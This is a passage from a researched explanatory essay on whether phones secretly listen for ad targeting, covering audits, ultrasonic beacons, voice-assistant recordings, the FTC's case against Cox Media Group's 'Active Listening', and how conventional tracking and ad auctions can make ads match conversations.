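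The argument about computing power has weakened too. In 2019, David Choffnes, who worked on Panoptispy, told Consumer Reports that turning so much audio into text would take "massive amounts of computing power". That is a good objection if a company transcribes millions of people's conversations on its own servers. If each phone transcribes its owner's speech, the company's servers do much less of the work, and the main drawback is the drain on the phone's battery.

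Kröger and Raschke also suggest that an app could use fewer resources by listening only at certain times or places, or by looking for particular words instead of transcribing everything. A former Facebook product manager, Antonio García Martínez, had objected that a phone would need to listen for millions of product names. Kröger and Raschke reply that it could listen for a few words that signal interest, such as "love" or "enjoyed", and analyse only the speech around them. Someone had already patented this idea for targeted advertising, but companies patent many things they never build.

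Researchers have recovered speech in the lab through phone sensors other than the microphone, as in *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026). This shows that such attacks are feasible, but not that advertisers use them.

### How much should a clean audit count?

Kröger and Raschke concluded that nobody had found evidence of phones eavesdropping for ads, but that nobody had disproved it either. They thought a sophisticated operation could go undetected, but declined to estimate how likely one was. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that eavesdropping is technically impossible.

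A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there when the search was likely to find it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that popular apps upload recordings, and that an audit would catch those uploads 90% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 2%. If they instead think there is a 20% chance that apps send hidden transcripts, which the same audit would catch only 10% of the time, finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 18%.

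Panoptispy is therefore good evidence against crude uploads from the apps it tested, but poor evidence against hidden transcripts. Kröger and Raschke add that companies probably have more money and expertise than the researchers who inspect them. That may be true, but if every failure to find eavesdropping is treated as a sign of how well companies hide it, the belief becomes impossible to test. It makes more sense to ask what traces a hidden transcript would leave outside the network traffic.

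### Permissions, indicators and battery use

An app must use the microphone to transcribe speech, and phones now make that harder to do in secret. Mobile Dev Memo's *Your phone isn't secretly listening to you for ad targeting* describes several of the obstacles. On iPhones and Android phones, an app needs the user's permission to use the microphone. Both systems show an indicator on the screen while the microphone is in use and let the user find out which app is using it. Android also limits when and for how long an app can use the microphone in the background, and Android 12 added a switch that turns off the microphone for all apps.

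Permissions are a weak safeguard because many people grant them without thinking. Kröger and Raschke cite a survey of 308 Android users in which only 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Permissions are more useful for ruling out particular apps. If someone sees an ad related to last night's conversation but has never given a shopping app microphone access, that app probably didn't overhear them, unless it bypassed the phone's security.

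The indicators are better evidence, although people can see them only while the screen is on. Apple introduced its microphone indicator in iOS 14, after Kröger and Raschke wrote their paper. An app that listened all day would keep triggering the indicator in front of very many people, many of whom already suspect their phones of listening. If a few screenshots showed the indicator during ordinary conversations and all named the same app, investigators would know where to start.

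These controls protect people from apps but not from the company that makes the operating system. Kröger and Raschke point out that nothing on the phone supervises Apple or Google, which decide when the indicator appears. The indicator therefore offers little reassurance to someone who suspects Google. Outside researchers can still study the phone's traffic and software, but they face the same difficulties as with apps.

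Normal battery use is stronger evidence against constant transcription than against listening for a few keywords. Recording and transcribing speech for hours takes power, and Wandera saw no significant rise in battery use. Listening for keywords takes much less, and Kröger and Raschke note that even very simple chips can do it.

### Code, insiders and motives

Inspecting an app's code could reveal a hidden transcriber that traffic analysis missed, but finding speech-recognition code proves little by itself. *DiDOTS* (Woszczyk and Demetriou, 2024), a paper mainly about hiding signs of dementia in transcribed speech, examined 10,070 popular free Android apps and found that 20.3% asked for permission to record audio. Of the 1,743 of these whose code the researchers could read, 79% contained speech-to-text tools. Most used Android's built-in speech recogniser, and nearly all of those had it for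 voice search. Very few of the app descriptions the researchers checked mentioned speech recognition, so users would have had trouble learning what it was for.

To find covert listening among so many ordinary uses of speech recognition, an inspector would have to work out what starts the recogniser and where the text goes. This is slow, and apps can make it slower by scrambling their code or downloading more of it later. iPhone apps are harder still to inspect because researchers have fewer tools for checking them in large numbers. Even so, if a company put a secret transcriber in a popular app, everyone who installed the app would have a copy of the evidence.

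A company that secretly recorded conversations for ads would also have to keep its staff quiet. Engineers would need to build the system, and salespeople or advertisers would need to use what it produced. No insider has come forward with documents or code showing that a major platform does this. An American marketing service called "Active Listening" claimed to use conversations to target ads, but regulators found that it used no voice data, according to a Federal Trade Commission statement quoted by Willison (2026).

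No outside investigator has publicly demonstrated that an app records conversations to target ads. A convincing demonstration would show an app capturing a conversation without permission, trace the data leaving the phone, and link it to an ad. Researchers and journalists would have good reason to publish such a result, and audits have caught apps misusing microphones in other ways, such as listening for inaudible signals in television adverts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticises the advertising industry, also says in *Is my phone listening to me?* that there is no evidence of secret listening for ads.

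The last argument is that companies have little need to listen, because they can learn so much from browsing, purchases and location. García Martínez also argued that conversation is hard to use without knowing the speakers and the context. Someone who says they would "kill for a new kitchen" may be renting a flat and have no plan to buy a kitchen. Kröger and Raschke reply that other tracking data has the same weakness and companies use it anyway. They are right that a company can want data it doesn't need, but secret recording would bring legal and reputational risks that ordinary tracking does not, so conversations would have to be valuable enough to justify them.

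Facebook would risk an enormous business for somewhat better ads if it recorded conversations. The maker of an obscure advertising library has far less to lose and can reach many phones through other companies' apps. The Panoptispy study found that an outside analytics company's code recorded GoPuff users' screens. A new audit could usefully focus on libraries like that one and search for text as well as sound.

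## When have companies really captured sound, or said they did?

Companies have used phone microphones for advertising. In the best documented cases, their software detected television programmes or signals too high for most people to hear, and did not need speech. Voice assistants have accidentally recorded private conversations. Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster, is the best-known company to have sold ads that it said were based on overheard conversations, but the regulator that investigated it said it had no such ability.

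### Ultrasonic beacons

The advertising company SilverPush wrote software that listened for signals, known as audio beacons, hidden in television ads. When a phone picked up a beacon, SilverPush would learn that the phone had been near the television when the ad played. Developers built the software into ordinary apps, and nobody outside the company had a list of them. SilverPush's patent attracted press attention in 2015, and a researcher began collecting apps that contained the code.

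In *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered some of these apps. A beacon was a string of five letters, each with its own tone between 18 and 20 kHz, a range many people over 30 cannot hear. No letter could repeat, and one had to be an A, which helped the phone reject stray noise. If the order of the letters counts, these rules allow about 1.5 million beacons, which is plenty for labelling ads. The software took in sound from the microphone and checked it for the tones about ten times a second. When it found a valid beacon, it sent the letters and details identifying the phone to a server without encryption.

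These apps could therefore keep a microphone on in the background, for advertising purposes, without the user knowing. That is close to what people suspect, but the software only looked for the tones and sent a short code. An audit like the one by Pan and colleagues, which searched network traffic for media files, would have missed that code.

Arp and colleagues scanned 1.3 million Android apps from December 2015 and found SilverPush's code in 39. They found more by searching for apps that antivirus programs had labelled "SilverPush", and by January 2017 the total was 234. *SoniControl* (2018), a paper about a tool for blocking such signals, attributes all 234 to the scan, which makes the code look six times as common in that collection as it was. Still, two of the apps had between 1 and 5 million downloads each, and the Philippine apps of McDonald's and Krispy Kreme also contained the code.

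Arp and colleagues searched for the beacons in 140 hours of television from seven countries, including India and the Philippines, and found none. They could not rule out that compression for internet streaming had removed beacons from the original broadcasts. They did detect ultrasonic signals in 4 of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities. Those signals belonged to Shopkick, an app that rewards people for walking into shops. Its users start the listening themselves.

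According to *SoniControl*, SilverPush claimed in 2015 to be tracking 18 million devices. The download figures make it plausible that millions of phones had the software, but they aren't evidence that those phones were ever within range of a beacon.

In March 2016, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, wrote to 12 developers whose apps appeared to contain SilverPush's code. The FTC (2016) objected that the apps asked for microphone access without an obvious need, and did not tell people that the apps could monitor television viewing even when not in use. SilverPush said its service was not operating in the United States. The staff warned the developers that they might be breaking the law if they misled users, but did not find that any had.

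### Recognising what is on television

Alphonso, another American company, identified television programmes and ads without beacons. Its software compared the sound in a room with known programmes and ads, much as a music app identifies a song, so broadcasters did not have to add anything to the audio. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that more than 250 games in Google's app store used the software. Some were aimed at children, and some could keep listening in the background. Alphonso used the information to target ads and to measure whether television advertising worked.

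Alphonso said its software did not record speech and that people had agreed to its use of the microphone. The games did disclose the microphone use, but few people would expect a game to track what they watch. The South Korean electronics company LG bought a controlling stake in Alphonso in 2021 and built its television advertising business around it.

Spain's football league used similar technology to catch bars that showed matches without paying for the right licence. During matches, the league's official app could turn on the phone microphones of users who had given permission and compare the sound with the broadcast. If the two matched, the phone's location showed the league which bar to check. The league acknowledged this in June 2018, after new European data protection rules led it to ask users for consent more explicitly.

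A year later, Spain's data protection agency fined the league €250,000, largely because the app did not make it clear enough when the microphone was on. The league disputed the decision, saying that the app turned sound into a code from which nobody could reconstruct a conversation. The agency's complaint was about transparency and consent, and it did not accuse the league of listening to what people said in bars.

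Many smart TVs also identify what people watch, usually by matching samples of the picture or sound against a library. In 2017 the manufacturer Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle allegations by the FTC and New Jersey that it had collected viewing data from 11 million televisions without people's consent and sold the data. In December 2025 Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL over similar practices. Those claims were also allegations, but manufacturers describe the technology itself in their settings and privacy policies.

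A smart TV can track what people watch without a microphone, since it already has the picture and sound it needs. Someone who covers the microphone but leaves the viewing data setting on still allows this tracking, which is more likely than surveillance through the microphone.

### Accidental recordings and the people who heard them

Voice assistants, by contrast, have certainly recorded conversations, though few of their owners knew before 2019 that strangers might hear the recordings. That April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to help improve Alexa, and that some of them listened to recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. The Guardian then reported that contractors working on Apple's Siri regularly heard medical consultations, drug deals and couples having sex.

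VRT judged that 153 of its recordings, about 15%, came from false activations. This is a poor estimate of how often assistants activate by mistake, because a contractor's leaked collection may not be typical. Google said that people reviewed about 0.2% of recordings, and Apple said that they reviewed less than 1% of daily Siri activations.

The reviews were meant to improve speech recognition, and none of these reports showed that reviewers passed anything to advertisers. But the companies had not made it clear that people might be listening, and anyone whose private conversation was recorded by mistake had good reason to be angry, whatever the purpose. Apple suspended its programme, apologised and said it would review recordings only from people who opted in. It also promised to delete recordings from accidental activations, which amounts to acknowledging that they happen.

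Users sued Apple and Google. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement filed at the end of 2024, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in one filed in January 2026. Both denied wrongdoing.

The Apple case seemed to confirm the eavesdropping belief because two of the plaintiffs said they had talked about Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants and then received ads for them. The case settled without a trial, so no court decided whether Siri had anything to do with those ads. Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles and had never sold it to anyone.

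Apple's $95 million settlement is weak evidence either way. A company may settle a claim, true or false, to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial, and the sum was only about nine hours' profit for Apple. The experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues are more informative. They found no advertising labels on accounts after commands to Siri, although they tested deliberate commands and not accidental recordings.

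### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group owns local television and radio stations in the United States and sells advertising services to small businesses. In 2023 it began offering them a service called "Active Listening", which it said could find customers by detecting what people said near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. A business could target an area with a radius of 10 miles for $100 a day, or 20 miles for $200, according to EMARKETER's *‘Active Listening’ pitch deck prompts questions about ad targeting and privacy*. Cox's website gave examples of useful remarks, such as "Do I see mold on the ceiling?"

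The sales copy in the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* (2026) began with the true claim that phones listen for wake words. It then described the profiles that companies build for advertising, and finally claimed that Cox could identify buyers from "casual conversations in real time". Cox anticipated the reaction: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Like many people who suspect their phones of eavesdropping, Cox treated waiting for a wake word as the same thing as recording conversations for ads.

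The technology news site 404 Media reported on the service in December 2023. It wrote that something the public had believed for years "may finally be a reality in certain situations", but that it was unclear whether the capability was in use on any device. Cox's pitch convinced at least one marketing professional, who told the site they had removed all their Amazon Echo speakers after a call with the company.

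Cox deleted the material and issued a statement, which Spangler reported in the entertainment magazine Variety (*Active Listening*, 2023). Cox said that its businesses "do not listen to any conversations" and only had access to an aggregated, anonymised set of data from a third party. But it still maintained that other companies' apps and devices collected voice data under terms that their users had accepted.

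The story returned in 2024, when 404 Media published a leaked sales presentation in *Here's the Pitch Deck for 'Active Listening' Ad Targeting*. In the presentation, Cox claimed to collect behavioural and voice data from "470+ sources" and named Google, Amazon and Facebook as partners.

Google, Amazon and Meta quickly distanced themselves from Cox. Google removed Cox from its advertising partners programme after 404 Media asked about the presentation. Amazon told Gizmodo that its advertising arm had never worked with Cox on the programme (*Pitch Deck Gives New Details on Company’s Plan to Listen*). Meta, Facebook's owner, said that Cox was only a general marketing partner and that it was asking Cox to make clear that the programme did not use Meta's data. These responses did not settle whether Cox could do what it claimed. Google had reason to drop a partner that boasted of spying on people,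 whether or not the boast was true.

### How a sales pitch became an admission

As the story spread, people treated Cox's advertising as a confession. TechSpot reported that a marketing firm "has admitted" to using a feature that eavesdropped through phone microphones, and described Facebook, Google and Amazon as its clients. The presentation described them as partners, which can mean little more than that Cox bought or sold ads through them.

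In September 2024, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced letters to Cox, Google and Meta in *Blackburn Probes Big Tech Platforms After Cox Media Group Admits It Listens* (2024). The office said Cox had made the admission to investors, but 404 Media had described a presentation to potential customers. A statement to investors sounds more like a disclosure than a sales pitch does, because a company that lies to investors risks serious legal trouble. Blackburn wrote "if this reporting is true" in the letters, but the press release's headline omitted this caveat.

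In the presentation's setup slides, Cox told clients to upload data about past customers, choose keywords and put a tracking pixel (a tiny hidden image that reports visits) on their website. Willison, a software developer who has long argued against the eavesdropping belief, pointed out that ordinary targeted advertising works this way. He guessed in 2024 that Cox's marketing team had invented an exciting name for an ordinary service and then took the metaphor too far.

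He was right that there was no listening. The actual service turned out to be even more basic than he had supposed.

### The FTC's case

In May 2026 the FTC announced complaints against Cox and two small firms involved in the Active Listening service, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. It alleged that the service used no voice data. According to the FTC, the companies bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a significant markup. Data brokers are companies that collect or buy personal data and sell it to others.

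The addresses belonged to people who the brokers presumed had particular interests or characteristics. Even the local targeting was false, according to the FTC. A business that wanted to reach people within ten miles of Orlando, for example, would get a list of people from across the country, only a fraction of whom lived nearby.

Some customers had doubts and received very specific answers. The FTC's *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC* (2026) includes a reply that 1010 Digital Works wrote for Cox to send to sceptics, which claimed that "voice related behaviors" made up 40% to 50% of the behaviour its system processed. Cox employees told customers that Alexa, Google and Samsung were among "570 different data sources" that supplied voice data. A small business owner who heard this might reasonably conclude that only someone with a real system would know such figures.

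The FTC made its orders final on August 26, 2026. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, a total of $930,000. The money is for the businesses that bought the service, not for the people whose addresses were on the lists. None of the three companies admitted or denied the allegations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Cox had said in May that its local marketing team relied on material from an outside vendor, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). That fits the FTC's allegation that 1010 Digital Works wrote much of the pitch, but Cox still repeated it to its own customers.

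The orders bar the companies for 20 years from misleading people about their use of voice data, people's consent or the companies' ability to target ads by location. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* (2026) defines voice data to include transcripts as well as recordings, so a company could not avoid the order by claiming it had used only text. The companies may still sell email lists if they describe the lists honestly.

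As with Apple and Google, no court tested the allegations. But the Cox case is better evidence than those settlements because a regulator investigated the service and stated what it found. The FTC would also have had strong reasons to report real listening if it had found any. Proof that Cox was recording people in their homes would have made a far more serious case than misleading small businesses about email lists. Cox had told customers that people "opted in" when they accepted the terms of their apps and devices, but the FTC said that accepting mandatory terms is not adequate consent to such an invasive service, and that real listening on that basis would itself have broken the law.

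The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for much stronger orders against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, including a ban on surveillance products and data deletion. The FTC (2026) replied that such measures would not fit the case because, under the facts it had alleged, eavesdropping "did not in fact happen". It also rejected the group's suggestion that the orders implied a company could secretly collect private conversations if it advertised the service accurately.

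### What a vendor's boast is worth

Cox was talking to advertisers, who were attracted by the ability to hear customers' conversations. Its claim only became damaging when the public heard it. People tend to believe a company that says something damaging about itself, and that might have been a good reason to take Cox seriously if it had told its radio listeners that it was recording them.

Cox's customers also had little chance of checking where Cox got its addresses. An email list looks the same whether it comes from a data broker or a network of microphones. If a few people on the list happened to need a new roof, a roofing company could take that as proof that the listening worked. Many people already believed that phones eavesdrop, so Cox only had to persuade customers that it had access to the results.

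The media buyer whose comment Jones collected had argued that if phones listened for advertisers, somebody would be selling the data. Active Listening looked like that product, so anyone who relied on the argument had good reason to reconsider when the pitch appeared. Cox's claims were worth checking, including which apps supplied the recordings, how the recordings left the phone and whether the service worked on someone who had deliberately talked about an unusual product.

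Researchers confirmed Appsee's boast when they found its recordings of GoPuff users' screens. The evidence for SilverPush's claim to be tracking 18 million devices is mixed, since researchers found its software in popular apps but no beacons on television. Nobody has produced any recordings to support Cox's claim.

### Which kinds of listening do these cases support?

"My phone is listening" can mean at least five things, and the cases support some of them much better than others.

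| Meaning of "listening" | Support from these cases |
|---|---|
| The device waits for a wake word | Assistants do this openly, and Cox's pitch began with it |
| It sometimes records by mistake | Strong: contractors heard such recordings in 2019, and the Siri and Google Assistant settlements concern the same problem |
| An app picks up sounds other than conversation | Strong: SilverPush, Shopkick, Alphonso and the Spanish football league's app |
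| Apps continuously record conversation to target ads | None: Cox claimed to do this, but the FTC alleged that it used no voice data |
| A government or criminal has bugged the phone | None |

Smart TVs don't fit any of these meanings, because they mostly monitor what is on their own screens. People may overlook this surveillance while they worry about microphones.

The cases closest to the eavesdropping belief each match only part of it. SilverPush and Alphonso used microphones for advertising, but to detect television, not to understand speech. Voice assistants accidentally recorded private speech, but nobody has shown that those recordings were used to choose ads. Someone who has heard about both could easily combine them into the belief that phones record conversations for advertisers, which the Cox pitch would then seem to confirm.

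## How can an ad match a conversation that nobody recorded?

Ads often match conversations because people leave data about the things they talk about. Someone thinking of buying a tent may mention it to a friend, but they will probably also search for tents, compare prices and visit a camping shop, and companies record much of this. One person's data can also affect the ads another person sees, although the evidence for this is weaker.

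Suppose Anna searches for a tent on Monday and looks at one on a camping shop's website. On Saturday she visits Ben, connects her phone to his Wi-Fi and tells him about the tent. That evening Ben, who has never searched for a tent, sees an ad for one on Instagram. Her browsing would explain the ad if it had appeared on her own phone. For Ben to get it, there must have been a clue in his own data, a link between him and Anna, or an advertiser showing tent ads to a lot of people anyway.

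### What the shop's website reports

When Anna opens the page about the tent, her browser probably also loads tracking code from other companies. A common example is the Meta Pixel, which sends information to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of how websites set up the Meta Pixel, found that tracking pixels are increasingly small programs rather than just hidden images, and can collect much more than the visit itself. The Meta Pixel can report which page Anna is on, what she searches for on the site, and the name and price of a tent she puts in her basket.

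The shop can then pay Meta to show Anna the tent again, which is retargeting. For this to work, Meta has to recognise her later, and advertising companies have several ways of doing that:

- A cookie is a small file that a website or tracker stores in a browser, usually with an identifying number. Two companies that know the same browser by different numbers can link them, which Google calls "cookie matching".
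- An advertising identifier is a number that a phone makes available to apps. Android users can reset theirs, and since 2021 iPhone apps have had to ask permission to track people with it.
- An email address works on every device. If Anna gives the shop hers in return for a discount, the shop can upload it to Meta in a list of customers, and Meta can look for an account with the same address.

Few people avoid this kind of tracking. *Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) combined a month of web browsing by about 1,130 American adults with scans of the sites they visited. More than 99% of them came across ad trackers, and about 95% visited at least one site with Facebook's pixel. For more than half of them, a single company, usually Google, could follow over half of their web activity. The browsing data are from 2022, and the scans covered only about three quarters of the visits. The scans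 show which trackers were present, not what each company did with the data.

Apps contain trackers too. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) cites a study that found 2,121 separate ad-tracking services in Android apps.

### What other companies tell Facebook

A shop can also send data from its own computers straight to Meta's. Nothing passes through Anna's browser, so she can't detect or block it there. The Markup's *Each Facebook User Is Monitored by Thousands of Companies, Study Indicates* (2024) describes how Consumer Reports tried to measure both this traffic and the kind visible in a browser. For the study, 709 volunteers downloaded three years of their Facebook data and shared it. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Facebook data about each of them.

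The number of companies varied widely around the average. One volunteer's data included nearly 48,000 companies, MediaPost reported, and 52% of the companies in the study appeared in only one person's data. The volunteers were also probably more interested in privacy than most people, so the average for the public could be higher or lower. But even a few hundred companies would be far more than most people could list.

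The data broker LiveRamp appeared in 96% of the volunteers' data, and large retailers such as Walmart and Home Depot were among the 100 most common companies. Some of the data described purchases and visits to physical shops. Ben is sure that he never searched for a tent, but if he bought walking boots last month and gave the shop his email address, the shop could have told Meta about the purchase. He may also have looked up a campsite on Google Maps, and Consumer Reports notes that Google combines data from its different apps to target ads. Meta or Google could guess that he might like a tent without having seen him search for one.

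### How Meta linked private browsing to Facebook accounts

Private browsing and deleting cookies did not always prevent tracking on Android phones, though people sometimes rule out tracking because they took these precautions. Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridges to Self* that Meta had used a hidden connection between the phone's browser and Meta's apps to get around them.

Many people use the Facebook app but are not logged in to Facebook in their phone's browser. The Meta Pixel could give that browser a number, but Meta could not directly tell whose browser it was. Meta found out through its Facebook and Instagram apps, which waited in the background for messages on certain local ports, numbered channels that programs on the same phone can use to communicate. When someone opened a website with the Pixel, the Pixel sent the browser's number through one of these ports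 to the app, which had a record of who was logged in and passed the number on to Meta's servers. Programmers say that an app "listens" on a port, but this did not involve the microphone.

Vlummens and colleagues visited about 100,000 popular websites from the United States and found such connections on 17,368, almost all of them due to Meta. On about 78% of the sites they checked again, the Pixel made the connection without waiting for the visitor's consent. The Russian company Yandex had used a similar method since 2017. Meta began in September 2024, and both companies stopped on June 3, 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. Meta described the matter as a misunderstanding with Android's makers. A group of American lawmakers said this explanation "strains credulity" in the *Letter to Meta Concerning Violation of Android Privacy Protections* from Rep. Schakowsky's office.

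If Anna had looked at the tent in a private window in May 2025, Meta could still have connected the visit to her account. The study shows that the data reached Meta but not how Meta used it to choose ads, and the method can't explain an ad that someone sees today. But the study does show that someone can take sensible precautions, still see a matching ad, and be wrong to think only a microphone could explain it.

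### How an ad wins a place on Ben's screen

Each time Instagram has room for an ad, Meta chooses from tens of millions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval*. A system called Andromeda cuts these to a few thousand that might suit the user, and larger models then rank them.

The remaining ads compete in an auction that the highest bidder does not always win. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* lists three parts of an ad's score: the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, and the estimated probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. Suppose, leaving quality aside, that the camping shop bids $20 for a sale and Meta estimates a 0.5% chance that Ben will buy. Showing him the ad is worth 10 cents on average. If a car insurer bids $60 but Meta estimates only a 0.1% chance that he will buy its insurance, its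 ad is worth 6 cents and the camping shop wins.

Machine learning models learn to estimate the probability from how people responded to earlier ads. Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025), a podcast for advertisers, mentions past purchases, items put in baskets and time spent on product pages as examples of the data they use. Meta (2025) introduced a large model called GEM to improve the predictions of its other advertising models. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the company now trains GEM on several thousand of the latest chips, which puts it on the scale of the models behind chatbots.

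These models don't have to identify why Ben might want a tent, and they don't have to be right very often. If the 0.5% in the example is accurate, 199 out of 200 people like Ben will see the ad and not buy the tent, and the shop may still be happy with the result.

Meta can make another kind of prediction if the shop asks for a "lookalike" audience. The shop uploads a list of its customers, and Meta finds other people who resemble them. Ben could be in this group without having met any of the customers. Search Engine Land explains that advertisers now leave more of these choices to Meta, whose system no longer starts from the audience the advertiser defined. The shop may therefore not know why Ben saw its ad.

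Many other websites and apps sell ad space through real-time bidding. While a page loads, the site sends out information about the visitor, companies bid on behalf of advertisers, and the winner's ad appears a fraction of a second later.

### Where could Ben's tent ad have come from?

Several of these processes could have put the tent ad on Ben's screen. In the table, "documented" means there is good evidence that companies use this kind of process, not that it caused this ad.

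| What could have happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ben looked up the tent after Anna mentioned it, and the shop retargeted him | Documented |
| Anna showed Ben the tent on his tablet, and the shop's website recorded the visit as his | Documented |
| Ben's own purchases or browsing suggested an interest in camping | Documented |
| Ben resembled the shop's customers | Documented |
| The shop was advertising to a broad group of people that included Ben | Documented |
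| A company treated Anna's and Ben's phones as one household because they shared Wi-Fi | Companies group devices this way, but including a visitor is only plausible |
| A company saw that the two phones were in the same place and gave Ben an ad based on Anna's interests | Plausible: apps collect the location data, but this use is unproven |
| Meta predicted Ben's interests from what his friends did | Plausible |
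| An ad came first and led to the conversation | Plausible, but hard to check afterwards |

The simplest possibilities are easy to forget. Ben might honestly say he never searched for a tent, even though he opened a link Anna sent him or let her use his tablet for two minutes. The broad campaign requires no information about Anna. If it is May and the shop is showing tent ads to most adults under 40 in the area, Ben would have received the ad even if Anna had stayed at home.

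This explanation can also apply to unusual products, even if they seem like harder cases, because there are so many ads. Meta (2024) said that advertisers had made more than 15 million ads in a month with its generative AI tools alone. Even an obscure tent can have an ad, and a small company that makes one has a particularly good reason to look for the few people who might want it.

### What sharing Wi-Fi can reveal

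Phones on the same home Wi-Fi usually appear to websites under the same internet address. Advertisers use this address to link a household's devices and show ads across all of them, according to AdExchanger's *IP Address Match Rates Are a Joke*. The practice is especially important for internet-connected televisions. If Anna and Ben lived together, Ben could easily get an ad because of something Anna had looked at.

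Anna's visit requires more assumptions. A company would have to recognise her phone from Monday, notice it at Ben's address on Saturday, link it to Ben's devices, and show Ben a tent ad the same evening. It would have a good reason not to link them after a single visit, since phones also connect to Wi-Fi in cafés and offices. Because Ben saw the ad on Instagram, either Meta would have to make the link itself, or another company would have to make it and send Ben's details to Meta. None of these steps is impossible, but people who offer shared Wi-Fi as the explanation for such ads usually make it sound more certain than it is.

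Apps could provide a more precise link. *Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) examines 52 software libraries that can scan for nearby Wi-Fi networks or Bluetooth devices. A scan can reveal where a phone is, because routers rarely move and databases list their positions. Some shops also have beacons, small Bluetooth transmitters that let an app work out which part of the shop a customer is in. The researchers found the libraries in 9,976 Android apps and ran nearly all of them on test phones, using fake Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals to see how the apps would respond.

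In the tests, 86% of the apps collected at least one sensitive kind of data, such as an identifier or a location. But under 2% collected the name or the hardware address of the Wi-Fi router that the phone was connected to, and only 0.32% did so for other routers nearby. Around 20% collected GPS location.

These are minimum figures, because each test lasted only 8 to 10 minutes and took place in the European Union, where privacy rules are stricter than in many other places. But the researchers chose these apps because they contained scanning code, so the average app probably collects less. If Anna and Ben both had an app that reported their location or router, a company could work out that they had spent the evening together. Girish and colleagues found that companies collect the data needed for this, but did not test whether anyone uses a visitor's interests to choose another person's ads.

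### How much do friends give away?

Ben's friends could also reveal something about him through what they post. The best-known figure comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell's *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), which concluded that a person's friends provide up to 95% of the accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting that person. The study measured something much narrower than whether a company could know nearly everything about Ben from Anna and a few others.

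Bagrow and colleagues collected about 31 million Twitter posts by 927 people and the 15 contacts each person mentioned most. They estimated how often an ideal program could guess a person's next word. Using the person's own earlier posts, it could be right about 53% of the time. Posts by eight or nine contacts worked about as well. The researchers estimated that with many more contacts, accuracy would approach a limit of about 61% using the contacts' posts alone and 64% with the person's own posts added. The 95% figure is 61% divided by 64%.

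Much of this predictability has little to do with friendship. English is fairly predictable whoever writes it, and people post about the same news at the same time. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with strangers, the limit was still 51%, about 80% of the maximum. Real contacts did better than strangers, so friends do reveal something, but adding the closest contact to a person's own posts improved predictability by only 1.9%. The study also gives an upper limit for guessing words, and nobody knows how close an advertising company comes to it when guessing purchases.

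Friends can get similar ads without any data passing between them. Anna and Ben may be friends partly because they both like walking. They may also be about the same age, live in the same town and earn similar amounts. A company that looked at each of them separately could reasonably show them both an ad for a tent.

### When the ad comes first

An ad can also come before the conversation and cause it. Suppose the camping shop started its campaign two weeks before Anna and Ben talked. Anna saw the ad, began to think about a camping trip and searched for a tent. Ben scrolled past the same ad several times and noticed it only after Anna's visit, so it seemed to him that the ad had followed the conversation.

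A trend can have the same effect even if neither of them has seen an ad beforehand. If a heatwave or a popular television series makes people want to go camping, Anna will be more likely to talk about tents and shops will be more likely to advertise them. The Twitter study illustrates this, because even strangers' posts helped to predict what a person would write.

Ben can partly check this. Meta keeps a public library of the ads on its platforms, which shows when each current ad started running. If the tent ad started before Anna's visit, it wasn't created because of the conversation, but the conversation could still be why Ben received it. To rule that out, he would need a record of every ad he had seen in the previous weeks, which almost nobody has. People can also notice the one ad that matches among many that don't, so some matches need no special explanation.

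### Targeting is often wrong

Independent tests have found that the data behind targeted ads are often poor, yet people who try to reassure others that their phones aren't listening sometimes describe advertising systems as almost all-knowing. For example, the Scientific American opinion piece *No, Your Phone Is Not Eavesdropping on You* describes algorithms that predict "your likes and dislikes with incredible accuracy".

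*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared data brokers' labels with people's survey answers about themselves. When 14 brokers labelled someone as male, they were right 42% of the time on average, worse than tossing a coin. They did better on interests. Of the people labelled as interested in travel, 73% were, but so were about 56% of the population. The bar was also low, because anyone who wanted to travel at least once counted as interested.

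Inaccurate data can still be useful to an advertiser. In another of the researchers' tests, six ad-buying companies tried to reach men aged 25 to 54. They reached the right group with 59% of their ads, compared with about 27% for ads shown at random. Targeting roughly doubled the hit rate, but about two in five ads still went to people outside the group, who may have wondered why they got them.

Companies also have trouble telling who owns which phone. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) tested LiveRamp, the broker that appeared in nearly all of the Consumer Reports volunteers' data, and Kochava, whose code was among the most common in the study of Wi-Fi scanning. Both companies had linked American voter records to phones whose users had given their age and gender in surveys. The voter record and the survey agreed on both age and gender in 22% of LiveRamp's links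 and 24% of the links that Kochava said were to a specific person. Allowing for chance agreement, the researchers estimated that only about 13% and 15% of the links led to the right person. The data are from 2019 and 2020, and the LiveRamp test had only 119 links, so today's figures could be quite different.

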